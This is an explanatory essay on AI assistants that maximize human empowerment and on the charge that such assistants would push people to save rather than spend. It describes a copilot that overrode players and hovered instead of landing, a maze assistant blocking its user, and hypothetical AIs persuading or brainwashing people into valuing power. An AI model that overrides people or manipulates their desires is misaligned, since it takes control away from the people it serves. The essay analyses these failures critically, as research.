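# Accumulation and enjoyment under AI assistance that maximizes human empowerment

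## Assistance by empowerment, and two kinds of human goal

Most research on AI assistants assumes that a helper should first work out what a person wants and then help to bring it about. A smaller line of research skips the first step and studies assistants that try to increase what a person is able to bring about, whatever that person turns out to want. Researchers call this ability empowerment. Artificial life researchers introduced the measure in 2005. Experimenters had tried it with human users by 2020, and researchers applied it to a coding assistant built on a large language model in 2025.

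Schooling, savings and skills add to what a person can do, while spending money, taking a holiday or finishing a long project tends to use some of that ability up. An assistant that aims to maximize empowerment might therefore favor the first kind of activity over the second. Nobody has yet tried such an assistant on decisions of that size, so most claims about this problem are inferences, either from the definition of empowerment or from what economists, psychologists and philosophers know about saving and enjoyment.

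### Why some researchers leave goals out

In the usual formal model, the assistance game, a person and a machine work toward the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer the reward from what the person does. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), describe how this inference can fail. People are not always roughly rational, though inference methods assume they are. The list of candidate goals may also omit the true goal, or be too long to narrow down from a few observed actions. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people may not know their own goals, or may change them.

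Du and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a robot that operates doors. A person wants to get to C. A robot that infers goals guesses B, opens only that door and leaves the person stuck. A robot that aims at empowerment opens B and C. It leaves A and D closed because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so neither adds anywhere new to go.

The choice also affects who does the work. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry the person through or clear a path. Du and colleagues want the second kind of help, in which the person still acts for themselves.

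### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), took the definition from the theory of communication. Treat a person's next *n* actions as a message, the world as a noisy line, and what the person perceives *n* steps later as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the sequence of actions, *S* is the later state, and *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what a person could do rather than what they do.

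Suppose an agent on an endless grid can step to any of four neighboring squares or stay put. After one step it can be in any of 5 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits. It can reach 13 squares within two steps (3.7 bits) and 61 within five (5.93 bits). The number of steps is called the horizon, and someone has to choose it. Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. A fixed box blocks some moves, which lowers five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can see and push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up.

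When outcomes are certain, as they are here, the measure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Unreliable outcomes lower it. Two switches that always light two different lamps give 1 bit, but if each lit the wrong lamp one time in ten, they would give about 0.53 bits. A hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result give 0 bits.

Work on empowerment used money as an example from the start. A companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment*, lists a person's bank balance, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium as special cases of having more options. *All Else Being Equal* even suggests, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who does not know what to do should go for status, power, money and control.

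Capacity is hard to compute outside toy worlds, and it includes things people could do but never would. Myers and colleagues therefore use a variant called effective empowerment, which they compute from how the person and the assistant actually behave. They measure how much information the person's present action carries about the state at a randomly drawn later moment, then add up these amounts over time, giving later ones less weight. If someone has a driving license but never drives, her ability to drive counts toward her empowerment but not her effective empowerment. They made this change partly because an assistant can observe only what people actually do. They also prove that effective empowerment is linked to reward under strong assumptions, though they tested their method only with simulated people.

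### Experiments with users

Du and colleagues also began with a simulated person. The person heads straight for a goal on a small grid, but the way is obstructed by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The assistant can move the blocks but does not know the goal. In one set-up, two blocks trap the person in a corner. In the other, four blocks surround the person at the center. The results below, each from 100 trials with random goals, are the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in those successful trials.

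| Assistant | Person in corner | Person at center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
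| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

The failures all occur because an assistant that is wrong or unsure about the goal sometimes puts a block on top of it. The person then waits on the next square, which gives the assistant no further clue, and both stay there until time runs out. The empowerment assistant never gets stuck this way, but its help is slower, and at the center it takes nearly twice as many steps as inferring the goal correctly from a short list. Du and colleagues conclude that inference is better whenever the list of goals is short and correct. They also built these scenes around a trapped person, the situation in which opening up space helps most.

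Their study with real people used Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls and could override the player. It earned reward for landing in the right place but could not observe where that was. In one version, Du and colleagues added a small bonus to the reward as a stand-in for empowerment. To calculate it, they simulated ten random continuations from each state and took the variance of the craft's final positions. This variance takes much less computation than channel capacity and is only loosely related to it.

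Twenty people practiced for 25 rounds and then flew 50 rounds with each copilot, in balanced order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the plain copilot and 33% with the bonus (p < 0.0001). Players reported that the copilot with the bonus kept the craft slower and steadier but somewhat reduced their sideways control, and they rated it higher for making parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them in control, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked. This is a gap in the evidence, since the method is meant to increase control. The landing rate is solid evidence that the bonus helped people with this game, but weaker evidence for empowerment itself, because the copilot optimized a mixture of landing reward and a rough substitute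 for empowerment.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Coding assistants often begin a suggestion well but then continue into a function the user did not want, which the user has to repair. An assistant could ask what the user intends, but questions interrupt the user's work. The paper's method, Empower, teaches the assistant where to end a suggestion.

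The method needs only finished programs. Ellis and colleagues cut each program at a random point and have a language model estimate how probable the actual continuation is, given the text before the cut. They keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop. The threshold was 1 in 16 in the version that users tried. So the assistant learns to fill in routine code and to stop where the program could continue in several ways.

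An inequality connects the method to effective empowerment. The information that a programmer's next word carries about the rest of the program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that word. A predictable word therefore reveals almost nothing about the rest of the program, so the assistant can type it and let the programmer reach the next real choice sooner. But the inequality gives only an upper limit. A variable name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does, yet the method would treat it as a decision for the programmer.

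Eighteen people took part in the double-blind user study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same underlying model without that training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

| | Empower | Capped model |
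|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more than its rival (p = 0.015). The differences in acceptance and in deletions were also statistically significant. A smaller majority, 61%, found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but with so few participants this could easily be chance (p = 0.240). Empower's acceptance rate was higher because it showed participants less unwanted text, not because they accepted more suggestions. On these averages, each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from its rival.

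People may simply like an assistant that interrupts less. The user study cannot rule this out, though in simulations with a language model as the programmer, Empower also led to more correct programs than a version capped at ten tokens. The lay summary published with *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 suggests instead that people enjoy having the easy parts done for them so that they can do the interesting work.

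Neither experiment bears directly on money, careers or leisure. The experimenters set the goal, and each task was over in minutes. Buying a car leaves a saver with less money, but neither study included a choice that left a participant with less to work with in the next round. The closest case is a lander whose copilot hovered instead of landing when the bonus was set too high. Empower is even less relevant to the worry about saving, because it never ranks a person's situations by how many options they leave open. It completes what is predictable and then stops. A household version might pay the regular bills and leave every other purchase to the person, but this is a guess, since Ellis and colleagues tested only competition-style programming problems.

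### Instrumental and consummatory goals

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early research, opens by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Nearly everyone would prefer to own one, even with no bottle in sight. The survey attributes this to preparedness, and gives the same explanation for why people would rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. But a corkscrew is worth having because people sometimes open a bottle. Afterwards they own one bottle fewer, and empowerment does not measure whether they enjoyed the wine.

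Owning the corkscrew is an instrumental goal, one that people pursue because it helps them attain further goals. Earning money, passing an exam, learning to drive and paying off a debt are other examples. People pursue consummatory goals for their own sake, such as drinking the wine, having a meal with friends, spending a week by the sea or finishing a novel they have been writing. The division is rough, since many goals are both.

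"Consummatory" refers to completing something, which only sometimes means consuming it. The term comes from research on animal behavior. The encyclopedia entry *Craig, Wallace* recounts that Craig, who studied pigeons and doves, distinguished in a 1918 paper between the appetitive behavior that starts an instinctive cycle and the "consummatory action" that ends it. When a hungry bird searches for food, the search is appetitive behavior and eating is the consummatory action. The philosopher John Dewey used the same adjective more broadly, for experiences in which an activity comes to fulfillment, which can include a novel as well as a meal.

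Attaining an instrumental goal usually increases the number of states a person can reach, while attaining a consummatory one often reduces it. Myers and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a family that loses many of its vacation options by having a child. Nobody wants an assistant that discourages parenthood for that reason. Klyubin and colleagues had summed up their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Everything else is not equal when someone badly wants a holiday, but an assistant that does not infer goals cannot detect this.

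An accumulation bias is a systematic tendency to favor gathering means over using them. There are four positions on whether an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment would have this bias, and whether the bias would harm the person.

Critics charge that the assistant would have people earn, study and save without end, and would treat each enjoyment as a loss.

Defenders answer that more options serve almost any goal, enjoyment included, and that the person stays free to use them.

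Others accept the criticism of the current measure and propose correcting it, for example by adding up how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals.

The last position holds that work, learning and even saving are often ends as well as means, so it rejects the division the charge depends on.

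## The charge that the assistant would have people save and never spend

The best-known version of this charge concerns AI far more powerful than a coding assistant. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that an AI at or above human ability could be safe without a detailed model of human values. It would only have to empower people, since wealth, health, knowledge and influence help with nearly any long-term aim.

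In the comments under Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that maximizes human empowerment would not care what he wants his power for. He expected it to be "against me doing those things, because I might spend my power on them." In another comment, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, credited Steiner with the point and added that such an AI would want him to accumulate resources without spending them, and to want to live that way.

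Byrnes set out the argument at length later that year in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). He argues that people gather power to get the things they ultimately care about, including truth, friendship, fun and kittens. An AI that maximizes their power helps them gather it but has a reason to oppose them once they start to "cash in".

Byrnes distinguishes power now from power later to explain how an AI could aim for people to have power and yet have a reason to stop them from using it. Someone who has power now can choose to have less of it later, for instance by spending her money. An AI that always aims at her later power therefore has a reason, every day of her life, to keep her from using the power she has that day. Byrnes accepts that an AI aiming at people's power on one fixed date, such as a day in 2048, would not have this problem, because what they did with their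 power in 2049 would not affect its goal.

The objection applies to more than money. Another commenter on Cannell's essay gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree during a protest. Both groups deliberately give up most of their options for a while. The commenter argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept the consequences. Cannell agreed that a pure empowerment objective favors saving over spending, but he thought a separate model of people's short-term wants could compensate for this.

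### A person with three coins

A small calculation shows how much of the charge follows from the definition of empowerment alone. Suppose a person has *w* coins and at each step can either spend one on something she enjoys, such as a meal, or keep them all. The horizon is three steps, and the state records only how many coins she has left.

If she starts with three coins, she can end up with 3, 2, 1 or 0. That makes four reachable states, and log₂ 4 is 2 bits. She can never spend more than three coins in three steps, or more coins than she has, so in general

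*E* = log₂(min(*w*, 3) + 1)

The last column below gives the option loss, which is the fall in her empowerment when she spends one coin.

| Coins held | Reachable states | Empowerment (bits) | Option loss from spending one coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none to spend |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 4 or more | 4 | 2 | 0 |

No purchase in this table ever raises her empowerment. The best that a meal can do is cost nothing.

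The result does not depend on leaving meals out of the state. If the state records them, she can reach four combinations of coins and meals when she has three coins and has eaten nothing, and three combinations after one meal. These numbers are the same as before, because empowerment depends on how many futures she can choose among, not on whether those futures contain meals.

The more things a coin can buy, the more empowerment she loses by spending it. Suppose each coin buys either a meal or a concert ticket, and the state records how many of each she has had. With three coins she can reach ten combinations, with two coins six, with one coin three, and with no coins one. Spending the last coin now lowers her empowerment by 1.58 bits instead of 1.

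The penalty is largest for people with the fewest coins. Going from three coins to one loses 1 bit, and so does going from one coin to none. A designer might try to offset the loss by crediting every treat with a fixed amount, say half a bit. The assistant would then approve the treat for anyone with three coins or more and advise against it for anyone with one or two. Protecting a last coin makes some sense, since it may be needed in an emergency. But a person with one coin may also need the meal most, and the assistant cannot take that into account.

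Now suppose she can spend a coin on a training course that later pays back two. If she starts with one coin, she ends up with two, and her empowerment rises by 0.58 bits. Spending that coin on a meal would instead lower her empowerment by 1 bit. So an assistant that maximizes her empowerment recommends the course and advises against the meal, no matter how much more she would enjoy the meal.

However, a person with three coins gains nothing from the course, because a fourth coin adds no reachable state. In this version of the example, the assistant would have her save up to three coins and would be indifferent to what she did with any beyond that, so it is too strong to say that the assistant would have her never spend.

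The ceiling depends on the horizon and on the limit of one coin per step. If the measure covered ten steps, the ceiling would be ten coins. If she could spend any number of coins at once, she could reach every balance from *w* down to 0, so her empowerment would be log₂(*w* + 1), which rises with every coin she adds. The empowerment she lost by spending a coin would shrink as she got richer, to only about 0.0014 bits when she had a thousand coins. But an assistant that maximizes empowerment and nothing else would still prefer her to keep the coin, because nothing else in its objective could offset the loss.

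The commenter who raised the submarine trip saw a related difficulty with the horizon in Cannell's proposal. If it is too short, the assistant neglects the future, and if it is too long, the assistant never lets people spend their money. The commenter doubted that anyone could easily find a rule for setting it.

### Why the assistant would persuade instead of forbid

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would not freeze a person's account, though one that maximizes only the number of coins in it might. With the account frozen, she can reach only one state, her current balance, so her empowerment is 0 bits however many coins she has.

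The next table compares three people who each start with three coins. It uses the original example, with a three-step horizon and at most one coin spent per step.

| | Empowerment after each step (bits) | Total (bits) | Treats enjoyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends one coin at every step | 1.58, 1, 0 | 2.58 | 3 |
| Is free to spend and never does | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Has a frozen account | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

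A person's total empowerment is highest if she can spend at any moment but never does. An assistant cannot achieve this by forcing her to save, since that would reduce the total to zero, but it could do so by advising her against each purchase or by changing what she wants.

Changing her wants would not lower her empowerment, which depends on what she could do. If she lost all desire for meals and concerts, her empowerment would stay at 2 bits.

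This gives a mathematical basis to the most serious part of Steiner's objection. He expected the AI to persuade him, or rewrite him, into wanting power as an end in itself. In his comment, he compared changes in a person's values to water running downhill. Some water collects in a nearby pond, but many rivers run to the same ocean, and a person whose values end up there has forgotten where they started. He thought a kind person and a sadist would both end up seeking power.

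Byrnes illustrated the same worry with two cases. In the first, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and on Tuesday gives them to a person to use for the rest of her life. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday onward she gathers more resources herself. The first result is good and the second is bad, but Byrnes could not see how the empowerment formula would distinguish them.

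Byrnes later gave a more detailed example, in which a system of automatic contracts manages cooperation better than trust and friendship do. If an AI installed this system and removed people's feelings of trust and friendship, people might be more empowered. Byrnes would still count the change as a loss, because he wants those feelings to survive for their own sake.

Rewriting a person's desires would take a machine far more capable than any in the experiments on empowerment. But an assistant could talk her out of a holiday if she simply trusted its advice, so this milder part of the charge would apply to an ordinary AI financial adviser built to maximize her empowerment.

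The argument about persuasion also depends on which version of the measure the assistant uses. The result would be different for effective empowerment, the variant that Myers and colleagues compute from people's actual behavior. If someone never spends, her choice never varies, so it carries no information about the future and her coins add nothing to her effective empowerment. An assistant using this variant would have no reason to persuade her never to spend. It would still have a reason to keep her from running out of coins, because without them she would have no choice left to make. Both predictions follow from the formulas, but nobody has tested them.

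### How economists decide when to stop saving

The standard economic account of saving, the life-cycle model, also tells people to hold on to money, but it gives them a point at which to stop. In this model people save in order to spend later, and they spread their spending over their lives so as to get the most enjoyment from it in total. A person should keep a coin only if it will be worth more to her later than it is now. Saving stops where a further coin is worth as much spent as kept. In symbols,

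*u*′(*c*ₜ) = *β*(1 + *r*) *u*′(*c*ₜ₊₁)

Here *c*ₜ is what she spends in period *t*, and *u*′ is the extra enjoyment she would get from spending slightly more. The interest rate is *r*, and *β* is the weight she gives to enjoyment one period later.

Suppose she has six coins and three periods left to live, earns no interest, and cares equally about all three periods. In each period, the first coin she spends brings 10 units of enjoyment, the second 6, the third 3, the fourth 1, and any further coins nothing. Her best plan is to spend two coins in each period, for a total of 48 units. Spending a third coin in the first period would bring her 3 units, but the same coin would bring 6 as the second coin of a later period. She would also lose by saving more than the plan requires, since holding back her second coin would give up 6 units now for 3 later.

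In the model, a person spends all her wealth by the time she dies unless she wants to leave a bequest, because any money left over would have brought her no enjoyment. Real people depart from this plan, but it shows what saving looks like when its purpose is later enjoyment.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment would give her different advice. The usual measure of empowerment is calculated over the same number of future steps from every state, as if she would always have that many steps left. If she can spend any number of coins at once, every purchase lowers her score, so the assistant would have her keep all six until she dies, without enjoying anything.

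A natural fix is to count only the steps she has left. This works well if she can spend at most one coin per step. With three coins and three steps left, she can spend one coin at every step and lose no more empowerment than she would lose anyway as time passes, because she could not use a third coin with only two steps left.

The repair works less well if she can spend freely. Until the last period, each coin she holds still adds a balance she could end with, so the assistant would have her put off all spending until then. At that point its objective would no longer favor any of her choices over another. Even if she then spent all six coins, she would get 20 units of enjoyment instead of 48.

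The life-cycle model and the empowerment calculation both value holding a coin for what its owner could do with it. In the life-cycle model, that value comes from the enjoyment the coin will eventually bring, which is also the reason to spend it. The empowerment calculation includes the value of holding the coin but leaves out the value of using it.

### Counting options

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare two sets of options by the freedom each gives to the person choosing. They proposed three axioms, each of which looks reasonable:

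- Any two situations that offer only one option give equal freedom.
- A choice between two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which set gives more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three has to judge freedom by counting the options.

An example shows why. By the first axiom, having only tea gives as much freedom as having only beer. Add coffee to both, and the third axiom implies that a choice of tea or coffee gives as much freedom as a choice of beer or coffee. Having only coffee likewise gives as much freedom as having only wine, so adding beer to both makes a choice of beer or coffee equal to a choice of beer or wine. Tea or coffee therefore gives as much freedom as beer or wine, regardless of which drinks anyone prefers. Similar steps work for larger sets.

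When outcomes are certain, empowerment ranks situations in the same order as this rule, because both depend only on the number of options. It therefore ranks all situations with one option as equal, which is the rule's least attractive feature. A woman who has spent her last coin on a wonderful holiday and a woman who has lost hers to a thief can each reach only one state, so both have 0 bits of empowerment. The owner of a frozen account with a thousand coins in it also has 0 bits.

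Counting options can still be reasonable. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of this field, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) describe a person who ranks "only *x*" and "only *y*" as equal even though she prefers *x*. They find the ranking plausible if she is comparing the two situations only by the freedom they offer. It becomes a problem when an assistant uses such a ranking to decide what would be good for her.

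Barberà and colleagues also describe a rival rule that ranks sets of options by the best option in each. A saver in the life-cycle model values her money roughly this way, by the best use she can make of it. Under this rule, a set containing only a good meal ranks above one containing only a bad meal, and adding options she would never choose doesn't change a set's rank.

A ranking that takes account of the quality of options does not necessarily answer the critics. The same survey covers several such rankings, and many of them accept a condition, used by the economist Clemens Puppe, that a set of options is always at least as good as any smaller set contained in it. With three coins, the person in the earlier example can finish with 3, 2, 1 or 0. After she spends one, she can finish with only 2, 1 or 0, so under this condition her options before spending are at least as good as her options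 after.

So a ranking that meets Puppe's condition can never place her higher after spending than before, however carefully it weighs quality. This supports the critics more strongly than the coin example alone, because it does not depend on logarithms or equal weights. If a purchase opens up no new options, an assistant that looks only at a person's remaining options has no reason to recommend it, so an assistant that recommends the meal has to count the meal itself.

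### The copilot that would not land

The most direct experimental evidence comes from the Lunar Lander study by Du and colleagues, in which the copilot earned a bonus based on a proxy for empowerment in addition to its reward for landing. They tested weights on this bonus from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots. The copilot did best at 0.001, the weight they then used with real players.

Raising the weight on empowerment made the copilot focus more on keeping the craft stable. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and just hover. Du and colleagues report, as a limitation of their method, that an assistant that mainly optimizes empowerment can prevent landing altogether.

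Landing is like spending a last coin, because a craft in the air can still go to many places but the round ends once it lands. Landing was also the purpose of the game. The commenter who wrote about submarines and protesters cited this result under Cannell's essay as empirical support for the objection. Cannell replied that the game is too short to be informative, since a pilot with limited fuel and years to live after touchdown would need to land.

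The result supports one part of the charge, that an assistant can keep a person from finishing something if it weights open options heavily enough relative to the reward for finishing. At the lower weight this did not happen, and players landed about twice as often as they did without the bonus. But the copilot was also rewarded for landing, a goal the experimenters had supplied. An assistant that knew nothing of a person's goals would have no such reward to balance its preference for keeping options open.

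The experiment is weaker evidence about the override. In the coin example, an assistant that takes away a person's control scores zero, yet the copilot took control away and still received its bonus. This is probably because the experiment used a substitute measure, the spread of places where the craft could end up after random moves. Du and colleagues note that the player and the copilot steer the same craft, so their empowerment is coupled. The bonus could therefore stay high when only the copilot was in control. A measure of the player's own control might have discouraged the override, though it would not have increased the incentive to land.

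Du and colleagues also give no landing rates for the weights that led to hovering, so the result gives little indication of how strong the effect is. The copilot acted directly on the controls instead of giving advice, and a player who disagreed with it could not simply ignore it the way a saver can ignore a recommendation.

Cannell's essay supports his own proposal with a second experiment that shows similar behavior. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) placed an assistant and a "leader" in a simulated maze. The leader's reward lay at the end of a tunnel, where there were few places to go. An assistant that planned only a short way ahead blocked the leader from entering the tunnel, but one that planned further ahead moved aside.

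A longer horizon solved the problem in the maze, but it makes the problem worse with coins, because it raises the number of coins a person must hold before the assistant stops objecting to her spending. A designer who extended the horizon to get an assistant out of people's way in a maze could make the same assistant more reluctant to let them spend their savings.

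## The defense that more options serve almost any goal

Cannell concedes that an assistant working only for a person's empowerment would favor saving over spending, but he argues that this matters little in the long run. He says the best plan for reaching any sufficiently distant goal is also the best plan for maximizing the person's empowerment. If so, only short-term enjoyment would need the separate model he proposes.

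### Convergence on distant goals

Suppose one person hopes to found a school in thirty years and another hopes to sail around the world. This year both would benefit from staying healthy, earning money and learning useful things. Their plans diverge only later, so an assistant that knew neither goal could still give both good advice now.

Cannell states the idea in terms of discounting, which means giving rewards less weight the later they arrive. He claims that, for a wide class of values, the plans that maximize a person's empowerment converge with the plans that maximize her values as her discounting shrinks toward zero. He sketches this claim without proving it, and he accepts that it fails for some people, such as someone who wants to die.

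Cannell also argues that because people's values change, a model of what someone wants today becomes less accurate the further ahead it is used to predict. An assistant that allows for these errors has to plan for a great many possible goals in the far future. He holds that serving all of them at once amounts to maximizing empowerment.

This argument is persuasive about the far future but weak about the near future. A woman of 30 can't say much about what she will want at 60, but she usually knows what she wants for dinner. Cannell also thinks short-term enjoyment is much easier to predict than long-term goals.

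He expects the short-term model to be needed rarely, because he regards most spending as converting one kind of empowerment into another. An evening out with friends turns money into social ties. The submarine trip, which a critic had offered as a counterexample, turns money into knowledge and a good story. His example of pure short-term reward is eating an expensive meal at home alone.

If Cannell is right, the assistant would object to fewer purchases than the critics fear. But its approval would still depend on how much each purchase adds to the user's options. It could prefer that she have dinner with a useful acquaintance rather than with an old friend who can do nothing for her.

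Cannell replies that the lunar lander game is too short for the two kinds of plan to converge. This reply also relies on what comes afterwards. Suppose a craft on a real mission has fuel for ten minutes. Staying in flight lets it reach more places over the next minute, but landing leaves far more options open over the next year, because a pilot who never lands is certain to crash.

This answer works for a landing that begins a mission. But in the game, the round ended at touchdown, so a longer horizon would have given the player nothing more to do. Similarly, a long horizon gives an assistant reason to help someone finish a degree that leads to a career, but not a novel that she will never publish and wants only to have written.

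### Most goals favor keeping options open

Cannell relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They worried about AI systems gaining power for themselves, but their mathematics applies to any agent that plans perfectly. Franzmeyer and colleagues, who ran the maze experiment, cite theoretical work on instrumental convergence to justify having an assistant give someone else more choices.

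Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals. They write the measure in capitals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Each reward function *R* represents one goal by giving every state a number. *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* onward if it pursued that goal perfectly, with rewards multiplied by another factor of *γ* at each step. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

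The paper also defines "most goals" exactly. A reward function gives each state a number, and these numbers can be rearranged among the states. An action is optimal for most goals if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements make it the better choice as make the alternative better.

Suppose a school-leaver can take an apprenticeship, which leads only to carpentry, or go to college. From college she can become a nurse or a teacher, or remain a student forever. She can never change careers, and all that matters is where she ends up. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes.

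| Outcome | Rankings in which it is best | Empowerment once there (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 6 | 0 |
| Nurse | 6 | 0 |
| Teacher | 6 | 0 |
| Student forever | 6 | 1.58 |

College leads to the best outcome in 18 of the 24 rankings. The main theorem of Turner and colleagues generalizes this result to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. It requires a symmetry in which the outcomes available in one direction match some of those in the other. If the second direction offers additional outcomes, going that way is better for most goals. Another of their results covers agents with any degree of patience, but it requires a stricter symmetry that few environments have.

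College is therefore the better choice for most goals, as the defenders claim. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would also send her there, but it would then favor her staying a student. As a student she can still reach three states, which gives her 1.58 bits of empowerment, while any career leaves her with 0. Staying is best in only 6 of the 24 rankings.

Turner and colleagues also prove a general version of this. For most goals, a patient agent should not settle permanently in any one state picked in advance. Their example is a robot that may pass through the center of a room but, for most goals, should not stay there. Keeping all one's savings forever also means staying in one such state, so the theorem that supports gathering options is also a reason not to hold on to them indefinitely.

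Gathering options is sometimes a mistake. In an example from the paper's appendix, going north leaves an agent three possible final states, while going northeast leaves only two of those three. With rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, POWER is 3/4 after going north and 2/3 after going northeast. Yet northeast is the better choice with probability 2/3, because the best final state is usually one of the two it leads to, and going north is a longer route to them.

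The theorems assume an agent that plans perfectly in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. They also count every reassignment equally, although Turner and colleagues note that some goals may be more likely than others. In the college example, wanting to be a nurse counts no more than wanting to be a student forever, which few people want.

Another difficulty is that the theorems concern POWER, and Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment is a worse measure of control. Suppose one firm makes its staff choose between a sabbatical this year and a promotion next year, while another lets them have both. At either firm, an employee can be on sabbatical or at work this year, and promoted or not next year. If next year's state does not record whether she took the sabbatical, her empowerment is 1 bit at each horizon at both firms, even though only the second firm lets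 her have both things she wants.

The appendix describes two small worlds with this structure. Empowerment is the same in both at every horizon, but for most goals POWER is higher in the world where the agent can collect both rewards. The usual empowerment measure counts where a person could be at the end of the horizon and ignores what she could enjoy on the way. Turner and colleagues suggest that counting whole paths might fix this.

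### A lower limit on reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a theorem that connects effective empowerment to reward directly. Rearranged, it reads

*J*² ≥ (*e*/*β*)² · *E*

Here *J* is the average reward a person obtains across the goals she might have, and *E* is her effective empowerment. The number *e* is about 2.718, and *β* describes how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones. Myers and colleagues believe this is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward.

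The theorem sets a minimum for reward, but raising the minimum does not always raise the reward. Suppose *β* equals *e*, so that *J* must be at least the square root of *E*. A person with *E* = 0.09 is guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.3, though she may be getting 0.8. An assistant could raise *E* to 0.16 and the guaranteed minimum to 0.4 while her actual reward fell to 0.5.

The proof makes three assumptions:

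- Her possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so no state is more likely than another to be the one she wants.
- She can eventually reach every state.
- The horizon is sufficiently long, meaning that *γ* is close enough to 1.

The assumption about rewards matters because people want some things far more often than others. Myers and colleagues say that if goals are distributed differently, the argument needs a correction that favors the states people are more likely to want. That correction requires some knowledge of what people want, which researchers in this area had hoped to do without.

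The reachability assumption matters most for spending. In the appendix, Myers and colleagues use it to argue that, for a given person and assistant, the state in the distant future does not depend on the present state or what the person does now. This is reasonable if she can undo everything. If she spends her savings, she earns them back, and after enough time her circumstances no longer show that she spent them.

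It does not hold for the school-leaver. She can reach all four outcomes from where she starts, so she appears to meet the assumption as Myers and colleagues state it. But if she becomes a nurse, she remains one, so her distant future depends entirely on her choice. The proof therefore needs more than the ability to reach every state once. Myers and colleagues mention that a world that keeps resetting, as a video game does between rounds, meets the assumption automatically.

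So the theorem covers a holiday that someone can pay for again out of next year's salary, but not having a child, selling a family home or spending the last of one's savings in old age. The charge of accumulation bias is most serious for these decisions, because an assistant that talked someone out of one might deprive her of something she could never get back.

### Flexibility and the later choice

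Economists have a separate argument for keeping options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. He assumed that a larger set is always at least as good as any smaller set inside it. Someone might also strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Kreps showed that such a person behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. In a simple version, a menu *M* is worth

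*V*(*M*) = Σ *pₛ* · max *uₛ*(*x*)

where *pₛ* is the probability that she will have taste *s*, and the maximum is over the options *x* on the menu.

Suppose she books a restaurant today and is equally likely to want fish or steak tomorrow. The dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 on average, while one that serves both is worth 10. If she already knew she would want fish, the steak would add nothing. A third dish that she never prefers would also add nothing, although it would raise her empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

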